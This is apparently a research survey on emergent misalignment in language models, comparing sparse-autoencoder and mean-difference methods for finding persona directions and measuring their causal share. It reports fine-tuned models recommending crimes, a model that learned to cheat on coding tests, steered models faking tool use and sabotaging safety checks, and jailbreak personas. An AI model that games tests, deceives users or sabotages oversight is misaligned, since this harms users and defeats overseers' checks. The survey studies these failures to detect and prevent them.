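# How direction-finding methods shape estimates of persona feature influence

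## Emergent misalignment, internal directions and the meaning of causal share

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour in a language model after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that adapts a finished model to a single task, often using a few thousand examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Other groups have since produced the effect with bad medical, legal and financial advice.

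In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. Its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money, whereas the original model had suggested freelance work. Fine-tuning on correct advice had no such effect, so the misalignment comes from the incorrect advice rather than from fine-tuning itself.

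### Scoring the behaviour

Researchers measure emergent misalignment by asking a model open-ended questions and having a second language model, the judge, grade the answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) use a typical procedure in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They ask each model eight questions and sample 30 answers to each question. The judge scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and the misalignment rate is the share of answers that are misaligned. Across four open models and three kinds of bad data, the models fine-tuned on bad data had rates between about 17% and 35%. The rate never exceeded 0.42% for models fine-tuned on good data from the same fields.

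The coherence threshold is there because a damaged model can produce gibberish, which a judge may give a low alignment score. This matters a good deal when researchers intervene on a model's internals, which can cause such damage.

Measured misalignment rates depend on the questions, the judge and the scoring rules. Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a list of 48 that they had fixed in advance. When Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, repeated one of the original experiments on an open model, they got 6.6% counting only coherent answers and 4.8% counting all of them. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a methodological critique, re-scored identical answers under different judges and different rules for scores that fall exactly on a threshold, and got rates from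 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and the judge still marked 5.88% of its coherent answers as misaligned. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence by itself. Rates become useful in comparisons that keep the questions, judge and thresholds fixed, such as causal share.

### Activations, directions and personas

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called the activation and written h below. The activations here come from the residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads and adds to. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model common in this research, has 48 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation.

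An activation h is a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a vector v of length 1. The dot product h·v, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far the activation extends along v. Some directions track recognisable properties of the text, such as sarcasm or refusal. Wang and colleagues found one such direction in GPT-4o, the "toxic persona" latent, and activations extend further along it after fine-tuning on bad data.

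The persona hypothesis is the usual explanation for why a direction for a kind of character would be related to insecure code. Before a model becomes an assistant, pre-training teaches it to predict a huge amount of text, and good prediction requires some internal representation of the people who wrote the text or appear in it, including villains and cheats. Later training favours one character, the helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this idea at length in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they credit it to earlier writers and are unsure how much of a model's behaviour it explains. On their account, a training example is evidence about the assistant's character. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a customer's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code shifts the model towards malicious characters in general.

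Wang and colleagues explain the same idea in terms of optimisation. Training adjusts a model to make the example answers more probable. Strengthening an existing bad character makes bad car advice more probable, but it also strengthens the character's other habits.

There is decent evidence for this. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned, presumably because complying with a request reveals little about character. Betley and colleagues saw much the same when they presented the code as material for a security course, but that result does not always hold. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers after training on the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.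 These rates are low enough for the judge's noise to matter, but they do not show the expected higher rate for the insecure code.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) object more directly in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. If fine-tuning just switched on an evil character, they reason, the character should appear whatever the question. They measured how far each question lies from the training data in the original model's activation space and found that misaligned fine-tuned models answer questions closer to that data more malevolently. The average rank correlation between distance and malevolence was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. In a separate comparison on four models, telling the original model to act evil gave an average correlation of only −0.08. But individual values ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and the model at −0.66 shows as strong a pattern under the instruction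 as it does after fine-tuning. The result is evidence against a uniform switch, but not against a bad character that becomes more or less active depending on the question.

Researchers can measure what a direction does without settling this dispute. The persona hypothesis matters to the measurement mainly as a reason to expect that a single direction, or a handful, causes much of the misbehaviour in many different fine-tunes. If Li and colleagues are right that the misalignment is tied closely to the training data, a direction with a large effect in one fine-tune may have little effect in another.

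### Steering and ablation

Researchers test a direction by changing activations while the model is producing an answer. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the activation along v and a negative α pushes it the other way. In ablation, they remove whatever part of the activation lies along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Since v has length 1, the new activation satisfies h′·v = h·v − h·v = 0. Everything perpendicular to v stays as it was.

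Suppose h·v is 4 for some token. Ablation brings it to 0, steering with α = −2 brings it to 2, and steering with α = −6 brings it to −2. For a token where h·v was already 0, ablation does nothing, while steering with α = −6 still moves the activation by 6. Negative steering and ablation both count as "suppressing" a direction, but they are different operations and can have different effects.

Steering strength is also hard to compare between studies. Vetter and colleagues multiply α by vectors whose lengths differ between models, while Wang and colleagues express strength relative to the typical size of an activation. Both groups increase the strength only as long as no more than 10% of answers are incoherent. They need this limit because strong steering garbles text. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a plain-language account of the work by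 Wang and colleagues, says that adding a single vector can feel like a "blunt instrument".

### Causal share

Causal share is the fraction of the misalignment brought in by fine-tuning that disappears when researchers ablate a direction:

causal share = (rate of the misaligned fine-tune − rate after ablation) / (rate of the misaligned fine-tune − rate of the original model)

In an invented example, the original model gives misaligned answers 1% of the time, and the misaligned fine-tune does so 31% of the time, or 13% with the direction ablated. Fine-tuning added 30 percentage points and ablation removed 18, so the causal share is 18/30, or 60%. The share would be 100% if ablation returned the model to its original rate, and 0% if ablation left the fine-tune's rate unchanged. It can also be negative, because ablation sometimes increases misalignment, as Li and colleagues found when they ablated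 one fine-tune with a direction taken from another.

The 60% figure is imprecise. If each of the three rates came from 240 independent answers, sampling error alone would give a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 76%. The answers are not independent, because 30 of them respond to each question, so the true interval is probably wider. A small denominator makes the share much less precise. If fine-tuning had added only 3 points, a one-point change in the rate after ablation would move the share by 33 points. Nadaf therefore reports a ratio only when the interval around its denominator excludes zero. Drake and Eberstadt ran their ablation on a model trained on bad medical advice because their insecure-code model had almost no misalignment to remove.

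### Three causal questions

Claims that a direction "controls" or "mediates" emergent misalignment tend to conflate three questions: whether removing the direction stops the behaviour, whether adding it produces the behaviour, and how much it contributed to a particular answer.

Causal share measures only the effect of removing a direction from an already fine-tuned model while it is answering. Removing a direction throughout training is a different experiment, since it can prevent the behaviour from forming.

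A direction that makes a model misaligned when added may not reliably suppress misalignment when subtracted. Vetter and colleagues steered models trained on good data along individual directions to make them misaligned, then steered misaligned fine-tunes the opposite way along the same directions. In two of their model families, the directions that produced the most misalignment did not suppress it consistently across the kinds of bad data. A direction may be able to produce villainous answers even if a given fine-tune produces them through a different mechanism. The effect of adding a direction may also depend on whether it is added during training or while the model is answering. Drake and Eberstadt got misaligned answers by adding a direction while a model was answering, but pushing a smaller model along such a direction during training on insecure code did not produce broad misalignment.

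It is harder to measure how much the direction contributed to a particular answer. Models choose their words partly at random, so a fine-tuned model that recommends bank robbery once may recommend freelancing the next time, with the direction unchanged. A fall in the rate from 31% to 13% describes the whole set of answers and does not show which of them depended on the direction. Strong activation during an answer is not enough evidence either, since, as Gupta and colleagues stress, correlation between an internal state and a behaviour may reflect surface features such as villainous vocabulary. A better test would hold the answer fixed and compare its probability with the direction present and absent. Nadaf tracks the probabilities of fixed answers to follow the progress of fine-tuning, but averages them over many questions.

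Causal shares measured by ablating one direction at a time need not add up to 100%, so one direction's share does not show how much the others account for. Suppose misaligned answers require two directions at once. Ablating either one stops them, so each has a share of 100%. If instead either direction is enough on its own, ablating one leaves the behaviour unchanged, and each has a share of 0% even though together they are responsible for all of it. A low share may therefore only show that the model can produce the behaviour another way.

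### Why a random control is needed

Changing the activations in any direction may alter a model's answers. A random control therefore repeats the intervention with a random direction, matched in length for steering or in number of dimensions for ablation. If ablating a random direction in the invented example lowered the rate from 31% to 28%, a share of about 10%, some of the 60% credited to the chosen direction may be a general effect of disturbing the model.

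The generic effect is sometimes substantial. When Drake and Eberstadt added a persona direction to a model, 2.83% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. For a more demanding steering comparison, Vetter and colleagues drew 50 control directions per model at random from the 200 that fine-tuning had strengthened most, so the controls also reflected real changes in the model. At their best coherent strength, the controls averaged between 0.06% and 0.20% misaligned answers, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the directions selected by meaning.

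The usual control for ablation, which is to ablate a random direction, is weaker than it appears. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, a random direction captures on average 1/5,120 of an activation's squared length. A persona direction may capture far more, so some of the difference in behaviour between the two ablations could come from how much of the activation each one removes. Nadaf acknowledges that the control in that study matches the number of dimensions but not how heavily the model uses them. If ablating a random direction has no effect, that is good evidence that the procedure itself is harmless, but weaker evidence that the chosen direction matters because of its meaning.

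### The two points in dispute

The formulas above do not specify how to find v. Some researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, and look for dictionary vectors that become more active after fine-tuning. Others average the activations on two contrasting sets of responses and subtract one average from the other, or train a probe, a simple classifier that separates labelled activations and whose weights define a direction. Researchers disagree about whether these methods find the same direction in the same model, and about whether the causal share stays the same when they change how they find, remove or add the direction. If the share changes, a figure such as 60% depends on the procedure as much as on the model.

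## The case for comparing sparse-autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, gives researchers a long list of candidate directions before they have decided what to look for. They train it on ordinary text, without labelling examples as good or bad, and then check which of its directions became more active when fine-tuning made a model misbehave. Comparing a model's internals before and after fine-tuning is called model diffing. Wang and colleagues obtained the best-known result on GPT-4o, and two other groups have applied similar procedures to open models.

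### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list of numbers z₁, z₂, …, zₙ, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each number by a vector of its own and adds up the results:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The sum ĥ is an approximate copy of h, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder vectors dᵢ and b to minimize the squared distance between h and ĥ over a huge number of tokens. Each entry in this dictionary is called a latent. zᵢ is how active latent i is on a given token, and its decoder vector dᵢ is the direction researchers use for steering.

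Copying an activation would be easy if the SAE could use all its latents at once. Wang and colleagues therefore kept only the 64 largest values for each token and set the rest to zero, which leaves about 0.003% of their SAE's 2.1 million latents active. Under this limit, an SAE can copy activations well only if its latents match patterns that recur in text, and people can recognise many of those patterns. But the training objective doesn't reward meaning, so some latents are hard to interpret.

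They trained the SAE on 136 billion tokens of pre-training text, using activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the version before assistant training. If the persona hypothesis is right, an SAE trained on these activations should already have features for the characters that fine-tuning strengthens. They then applied the SAE, unchanged, to the chat model and its fine-tunes. This works only if the SAE still describes the new activations, which is plausible after a short round of fine-tuning and less so after a long one.

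### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The search starts from 44 open-ended questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues ran the original model and a misaligned fine-tune on these questions and averaged each latent's activation over all the tokens except those of the system message, the standing instructions at the top of a chat. The score of latent i is the change in that average:

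Δᵢ = (average zᵢ after fine-tuning) − (average zᵢ before)

They averaged each latent's score over nine misaligned fine-tunes, eight trained on obviously incorrect advice and one on insecure code. They then numbered the latents by rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest average increase, and kept the top 1,000 as candidates.

The researchers then steered the original GPT-4o along each candidate latent's decoder vector, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation in that layer. They kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment. Because some latents garble text at lower strengths than others, they tested each of the 40 at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest one that kept incoherent answers within the 10% limit. Ten latents controlled misalignment most strongly. Steering the misaligned fine-tuned models in the opposite direction along these ten reduced their misalignment.

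The researchers described the ten latents by reading the texts on which each was most active, with OpenAI's o3 suggesting explanations. They had already selected the latents by how steering with each one affected the behaviour of the model under study, so an appealing description could not influence the selection.

| Latent | Description | Rank when only the fine-tuning data is used |
|---|---|---|
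| #10 | toxic persona | 58 |
| #89 | sarcastic advice | 73 |
| #31 | sarcasm and satire | 45 |
| #55 | sarcasm in fiction | 47 |
| #340 | "what not to do" | 795 |
| #274 | conflict in fiction | outside the top 1,000 |
| #401 | miscellaneous fiction and narration | 573 |
| #249 | understatement | 322 |
| #269 | scathing review | 316 |
| #573 | first-person narrative | outside the top 1,000 |

### What the ten latents do

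Latent #10 had the largest steering effect. It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training text and, in chats, on jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its rules), especially those that assign the model a lawless character to play. Its peak activation is higher on a randomly chosen persona jailbreak of this kind than on a randomly chosen ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and higher than on another kind of jailbreak 93% of the time. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o along #10, it answered like a comically evil villain, for example asking for unlimited control over everyone's lives when offered a single wish.

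Several of the other latents involve sarcasm. Latent #89 is active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, #31 on reports of sarcastic speech, and #55 on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. Their decoder vectors are more alike than those of random latents but far from identical.

The latents also have different effects. Steering along #10 makes the model recommend more illegal acts but does not make it less accurate, whereas steering along #31 can produce factual errors. Latent #55 is the most effective at producing absurd or satirical answers. The fine-tuned models differ in ways that partly match these effects. Models trained on obviously incorrect advice tend to activate #31 and #55, and they give more absurd answers. Models trained on subtly incorrect advice tend to activate #249, the understatement latent. This suggests, though not conclusively, that emergent misalignment is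 a mixture of several characters in proportions that depend on the training data. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matches that of any single latent.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues helps explain why training on bad advice about cars would strengthen a villain persona. They steered the original model towards #10 and measured its loss, which is lower when the model assigns the training answers higher probability. The loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Strengthening #10 therefore helps the model fit bad advice even if nothing else changes, as their optimisation account of the persona hypothesis requires.

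### Latent #10 as a warning sign

Across the fine-tunes that Wang and colleagues compared, the increase in latent #10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Averaging the activation over the tokens of a single question was often enough to tell them apart. The latent also became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers did not appear until the share of bad data reached somewhere between 25% and 75%.

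A model trained to cheat on coding tests gave a similar result. It scored 0% on the main misalignment questions, yet #10 was more active than in a comparison model that had not learned to cheat, and other tests showed that the cheating model was more deceptive. Such a case counts as an early warning if those other tests are a better guide than the misalignment questions, and otherwise as a false alarm. Conversely, some models fine-tuned on human-written answers were scored as misaligned without much activity in #10. Their answers were often borderline incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think a different process was responsible. If they are right, #10 tracks one route to misbehaviour and will miss some answers that a judge would mark as misaligned.

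Wang and colleagues first ranked the latents on questions already known to expose the problem, which made the relevant latents easier to find. An auditor looking for unknown misbehaviour would have no such questions, so the researchers repeated the ranking on 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset. Latent #10 dropped to 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked between 45th and 73rd. These are still very high positions among 2.1 million latents, and somebody who read descriptions of the top 100 would find all four. But two of the ten latents fell out of the top 1,000, and the steering step still requires some test of the misbehaviour in question.

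### Reading a mean difference with an SAE

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, used a less compute-intensive procedure on two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They started before they knew of OpenAI's work and stopped when they learned of it, so the project is only a partial replication. Their SAEs, trained on activations from the chat models, have 131,072 latents and, like OpenAI's, allow about 64 to be active per token.

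After fine-tuning each model on bad medical advice, they averaged its activation at the last token before the answer over a set of prompts, then subtracted the original model's average on the same prompts. The resulting vector, δ, is the average change that fine-tuning made to the model's activation as it starts to answer. They kept the 200 latents whose decoder vectors had the highest cosine similarity to δ.

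This ranking differs from OpenAI's. A latent scores highly if its decoder vector points roughly the same way as δ, whether or not its encoder activation is higher. In effect, the researchers use the SAE to interpret a direction they obtained by subtracting averages.

To test the 200 latents, they wrote 32 questions with one aligned and one misaligned option, such as whether to return a lost wallet or keep the cash, and measured how much steering changed the probability of the misaligned option. This test is quick but crude, because a latent that merely favours the letter A would also affect the score. The latents with the largest effects were around layers 7 to 11 in Llama and 11 to 15 in Qwen. They picked ten latents in each model using these scores, descriptions written by Anthropic's Claude, and their own inspection. These include latents for jailbreaks that request an evil character and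 for psychological manipulation in Llama, and for sarcasm, fictional villains and cruelty in Qwen. Ablating the ten together reduced the misalignment rate in both models, though not to zero.

The chosen latents have small cosine similarities with δ, between 0.077 and 0.141. At 0.141, the decoder vector accounts for about 2% of the squared length of δ. So each latent, however readable, describes a very small part of how fine-tuning changed the activations. A small part of the change can still have a large effect on behaviour, but the low similarities are a reason not to treat a high-ranking latent as a summary of the fine-tune.

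The ranking is fairly stable when the fine-tuning is repeated with different random seeds. In Llama, 145 of the top 200 latents were the same across all three seeds, including all ten of the chosen ones. In Qwen, 158 were the same, but only five of the chosen ten appeared in all three runs, and nine in at least two. Much of the turnover comes from latents near the cut-off, since between 93% and 100% of the top 100 in one run were in the top 200 of the others.

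Many of the "bad" latents in Llama also became more active when Arditi and Chen fine-tuned the model on good medical advice. The increase was larger after bad advice, but the increase after good advice was still large enough to surprise them. A tentative explanation is that the original chat model keeps these latents unusually inactive, so almost any fine-tuning lets their activity recover a little. Whatever the reason, a simple before-and-after comparison can blame bad data for changes that ordinary fine-tuning would also have caused.

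The text used to train the SAE also matters. Arditi and Chen trained their main SAEs on about 70% pre-training text, 30% chats and 0.5% examples of the kind that cause emergent misalignment, because they expected the relevant latents to belong to the assistant's character and appear mostly in chats. They trained three more SAEs on different mixtures for one layer of Llama. In this first comparison, SAEs trained on pre-training text yielded substantially fewer latents relevant to misalignment than SAEs trained on chats.

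OpenAI's SAE was trained only on pre-training text and still captured the toxic persona, but it had 16 times as many latents and over 200 times as much training data. Scale may make up for the lack of chat data. With a small SAE, though, the choice of training text partly determines which causes of misalignment researchers can find.

### Subtracting the effect of harmless fine-tuning

Vetter and colleagues deal with the problem of good data directly. For each kind of bad advice they fine-tuned a second copy of the model on good advice from the same field, and scored each latent by the difference between the two copies:

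Δᵢ = (average zᵢ after bad advice) − (average zᵢ after good advice)

Suppose a latent's average activation is 0.2 in the original model, 0.5 after fine-tuning on good medical advice and 0.9 after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice gives an increase of 0.7, while comparing the two fine-tuned models gives a difference of 0.4. A latent that rises equally in both fine-tuned models scores zero in the second comparison.

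They applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, with medical, legal and security advice. For Llama and Qwen they used the SAEs that Arditi and Chen released, and for the two Gemma models they used a public collection called Gemma Scope. Most of the 200 latents with the largest increases had no obvious connection with misalignment and responded, for example, to particular tokens or to the structure of a conversation. But in all four models, the top 200 also included latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play.

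The researchers then chose about 30 latents per model by reading their descriptions, prioritizing those about uncensored characters, harm, deception or mockery. Steering with about a fifth of these latents made models trained on good advice misaligned: nine of 29 in Gemma 3, seven of 39 in Gemma 2, five of 25 in Qwen and four of 33 in Llama. The strongest, a jailbreak-persona latent in Gemma 3, produced 62% misaligned answers with incoherence under 10%. Fine-tuning the same model on bad advice had produced at most 35% misaligned answers, but steering may push the latent much further than fine-tuning does.

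Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between a latent's rank and its steering effect in any of the models. In Gemma 2, a latent for sarcastic praise ranked fourth or fifth in all three fields, but the highest rate it produced was about 10%. A latent for megalomaniac declarations ranked 174th, 74th and 330th and produced about 36%. The ranking is therefore a coarse filter, and the steering tests determine which latents are selected. Ranking by something other than activation change may help. OpenAI found more latents that steer misalignment among the top 100 when it ranked them by attribution, an estimate of how much each latent contributes to the model's output.

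The results of the two studies of open models partly agree. Three of the four latents that made Llama misaligned, and one of the five that did so in Qwen, were on Arditi and Chen's lists, even though the two groups ranked latents differently and used different comparison models. Both groups used the same Llama and Qwen SAEs, so this agreement is better evidence about the selection procedure than about the SAEs themselves.

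### Latents that fall during fine-tuning

Ranking latents by how much their activation increased can only find features that fine-tuning strengthened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, examined the 1,000 latents in the same SAE whose activation fell most. Steering misaligned models towards some of these latents made the models behave well again. Many of the ten most effective latents are active on answers, explanations and advice, including planning advice and supportive advice between peers.

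Latent #-1, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" latent, was the one whose activation fell the most, and it was also the most effective at re-aligning the models. Adding it back brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned fine-tune, whereas steering with any of the other re-aligning latents increased incoherence. In web text, it is active on instructional prose that reads somewhat like ChatGPT, and in chats it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

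The original search could not have found the helpful-assistant latents, for two reasons. First, it ranked latents by how much their activation increased after fine-tuning, so those whose activation fell never became candidates. Second, even if it had ranked latents by the size of the change in either direction, many of these would have failed the next step, which keeps only latents that make the original model misbehave, because pushing that model away from many of the best re-aligning latents has only a limited effect. OpenAI concludes that the toxic persona and related latents cause misalignment, while the helpful-assistant latents protect against it.

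The open models show the same pattern. Vetter and colleagues found that training on bad advice weakened latents for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity. Strengthening one such latent in models trained on bad medical advice cut the misalignment rate from 22.9% to 1.7% in Llama, from 20.7% to 2.5% in Qwen and from 27.5% to 1.3% in Gemma 2. In Gemma 2, the latent was for polite expressions of uncertainty.

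Steering adds a fixed amount at every token, perhaps far more than fine-tuning removed, so these results do not show that losing the latent caused the misalignment. They do reveal a limitation of causal share. If misalignment comes partly from the loss of a latent, ablating its direction only removes more of that latent, so a helpful-assistant latent could matter a great deal and still have a causal share of zero or less.

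### The claim for SAEs, and the objections to it

Wang and colleagues present their results as encouraging for methods that learn features without labels. They say the SAE "immediately yielded a set of hypotheses to investigate with causal experiments", and that they made faster progress with it than with simpler ways of finding directions. Researchers who average or classify contrasting examples must choose the contrast beforehand, but with an SAE they can discover that sarcasm and understatement are involved without having thought of either.

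The best support for this comes from the model that cheated on coding tests. Wang and colleagues repeated their search on it with the same SAE but with questions about deception and sabotage, and found two latents other than the toxic persona. One, for characters who deceive others, was the second most effective at making GPT-4o pretend to have used tools it lacked. The other, for descriptions of crimes, was the most effective at making it sabotage safety checks. The toxic persona latent did not make GPT-4o pretend to use tools more often. A single SAE could therefore be used to find different causes for different kinds of misbehaviour, which could not be expected of a direction fitted to one contrast.

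The SAE's dictionary may lack the latent that matters. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For an SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. An SAE is evidently not a list of the features a model uses. Arditi and Chen's results were stable across seeds, but that doesn't address this problem, because they repeated the fine-tuning and kept the SAE fixed.

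An SAE can find a useful latent even if its dictionary is incomplete or not unique. If steering along latent #10 makes GPT-4o misaligned, the direction has that effect however the SAE found it. Broadly similar themes also appear in several models with separately trained SAEs. However, finding no latent for some motive does not show that the model lacks that motive, because the dictionary may be incomplete.

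The choice of SAE also affects measurements of individual latents. One SAE might have four overlapping sarcasm latents where another has two, so removing "the sarcasm latent" would presumably have a different effect with each SAE, even though the model is the same.

Human curation is a more serious problem for the two studies of open models than for OpenAI's. Vetter and colleagues chose latents whose descriptions resembled what earlier work had reported, and they acknowledge that the process is subjective and may miss latents without an obvious connection to misalignment. Some of the agreement between studies therefore comes from how the latents were chosen. Vetter and colleagues curated partly because testing one latent at one strength took 40 to 90 minutes on the smaller models and three to five hours on Gemma 3.

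The random controls are some evidence that the curators did not overlook many powerful latents. The 50 latents drawn from the top 200 in Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen almost never produced coherent misaligned answers, and a sample of that size should have caught some powerful latents if there were many. OpenAI's search steered with all 1,000 candidates before anyone interpreted the survivors, so human judgement could not have excluded any candidates before steering. But "miscellaneous fiction" and "first-person narrative" are not very informative names for causes of misalignment, so the claim that the causes are readable holds better for some of the ten latents than for others.

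Finally, the method needs a second model for comparison, and a third if researchers want to subtract the effect of harmless fine-tuning. A developer checking its own fine-tune can easily meet this requirement, because it has the original model and can train a harmless copy. After finding a latent, the developer can also monitor it in later models without repeating the search. The comparison is harder for an outsider who has only the finished model, or when the two models differ greatly. Wang and colleagues note that their fine-tuning was brief and narrow, which left the representations largely intact and made misalignment one of the most conspicuous changes. After longer training, an SAE fitted to the original model may describe the new one badly, and it has no latent for a direction that fine-tuning created. For such cases, Wang and Vetter and their respective colleagues suggest crosscoders,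 which learn one dictionary from the activations of both models.

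## The case for averaging the difference between contrasting responses

Researchers who already know which trait they are looking for can use a mean-difference direction instead of a dictionary. This direction is the average activation on responses that show the trait minus the average on responses that show its opposite. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues built this idea into a standard procedure that needs only the original model and a plain-language description of the trait. They call the direction it produces a persona vector.

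### Extracting a persona vector

Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, followed the procedure for seven traits, including "evil", in three models. They first wrote five positive and five negative instructions for each trait, so that the result would not depend on one wording. For "evil", the positive instructions told the model to show evil intentions and focus on harming people, and the negative ones steered it towards being good. They also wrote 20 questions that give the trait a chance to appear. For "evil", one question several groups use is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. Asking all 20 questions under each instruction gives 100 responses for each side.

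The model does not always follow its instructions, so a judge model scores every response from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence. Wu and Henriksson kept only responses that scored at least 50 on both. Without this filter, if the model refused half of the "evil" requests, those refusals would be included in the "evil" average, and the vector would partly represent refusal.

They then ran the remaining responses through the model and recorded the activation at every layer. Averaging over the tokens of a response gives one vector per response and layer, and the persona vector at a layer is

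v = (average over responses showing the trait) − (average over responses showing the opposite)

Some researchers instead use the activation at a single token, such as the last token of the prompt. Averaging over response tokens suits traits that appear across a whole answer rather than in any particular word.

The choice of negative responses matters as much as the choice of positive ones. *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes the suppressing instructions in this procedure as "neutral", whereas Wu and Henriksson asked for the opposite trait. Subtracting conspicuously kind answers from evil ones gives a different vector than subtracting ordinary answers, because the kind answers have peculiarities of their own.

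The procedure gives a separate vector for each layer, so researchers have to choose one. Wu and Henriksson used a layer about halfway through each model because earlier steering work had found middle layers the most effective. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) instead tried several layers and steering strengths for 53 traits. In the open model Qwen3-8B, the best layers were close together, and layer 20 was the most common.

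Using a fixed layer is still a compromise. In *SYNC*, Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) tracked how closely the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched two trait vectors while the model wrote an answer. The best-matching layers differed between the traits and changed as the answer went on. This suggests that no single layer captures everything about a trait, though a close match is not the same as a large steering effect.

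### Three contrasts with one name

Researchers use "mean difference" for at least three subtractions, and each answers a different question.

An instruction contrast, such as the one above, compares the original model's responses under opposite instructions. The resulting direction describes how the model's activations change when it plays an evil character. Researchers can find this direction before any misaligned fine-tune exists, but they need further evidence to show that fine-tuning on bad data strengthens it.

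An answer contrast compares one misaligned fine-tune's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, did this for three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ran one misaligned and one aligned answer to each of 50 questions through each model. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer, subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one, and averaged the differences over the 50 pairs. The medical model had written all the answers, so the financial and sports models were processing text they had not written.

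A before-and-after contrast compares the model before and after fine-tuning on the same text. Arditi and Chen's vector δ, for example, is the average change at the last token before the answer. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) finds moderate to high similarity between such changes on training prompts and on evaluation prompts. Nadaf compared the changes across three misaligned fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and measured a similarity of 0.90, against 0.11 for matched random changes to the weights. This contrast comes closest to measuring what fine-tuning did, but it needs both models and, as the good-advice experiments showed, it also picks up the effects of harmless fine-tuning.

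An invented example shows how much the two contrasts can differ. Activations along some direction average 1 in the original model, whichever answer it processes. In the misaligned fine-tune, they average 4 on aligned answers and 5 on misaligned ones. The answer contrast gives 5 − 4 = 1, while the before-and-after contrast gives 3 on the aligned answers and 4 on the misaligned ones. The answer contrast is smaller because it subtracts out the increase of 3 that both kinds of answer share. Conversely, if the original model already separates kind answers from cruel ones and fine-tuning doesn't change that separation, only the answer contrast will detect it.

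Two studies can both report "the mean-difference direction" for misalignment but have quite different vectors, because they contrasted different responses. If the vectors' causal shares differ, the reason may be the choice of contrast rather than a difference between the models.

### The theoretical case

Two 2023 results by Nora Belrose and colleagues support subtracting averages, even though the method looks crude next to training an SAE or a classifier. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published an explanation of both results.

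The first result concerns removing a trait from activations. Suppose researchers label each activation 1 if the trait is present and 0 if it is absent, and let d be the difference between the two groups' average activations. A linear classifier scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries. Belrose and colleagues proved that editing the activations stops every linear classifier from predicting the label better than a constant guess if and only if the edit reduces d to zero.

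Ordinary ablation meets the condition. If v is d scaled to length 1, then ablating v changes the difference between the averages to

d − (d·v)v = 0

The mean difference d is the only single direction whose ablation fully erases a labelled distinction. Ablating any other unit direction u leaves a nonzero difference between the class means, d − (d·u)u. So if researchers ablate an SAE latent whose decoder vector only roughly matches d, a linear classifier can still partly recover the label.

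The second result, which EleutherAI calls "worst-case optimal", concerns steering. A researcher does not know how the model represents the trait. But if the model somewhere computes a linear score for it, β·h + c, with unknown weights β, and that score predicts the researcher's labels better than always giving the same answer, then β·d must be positive. If β·d were zero or negative, the score would on average be no higher when the trait was present than when it was absent, and it could not beat the constant guess.

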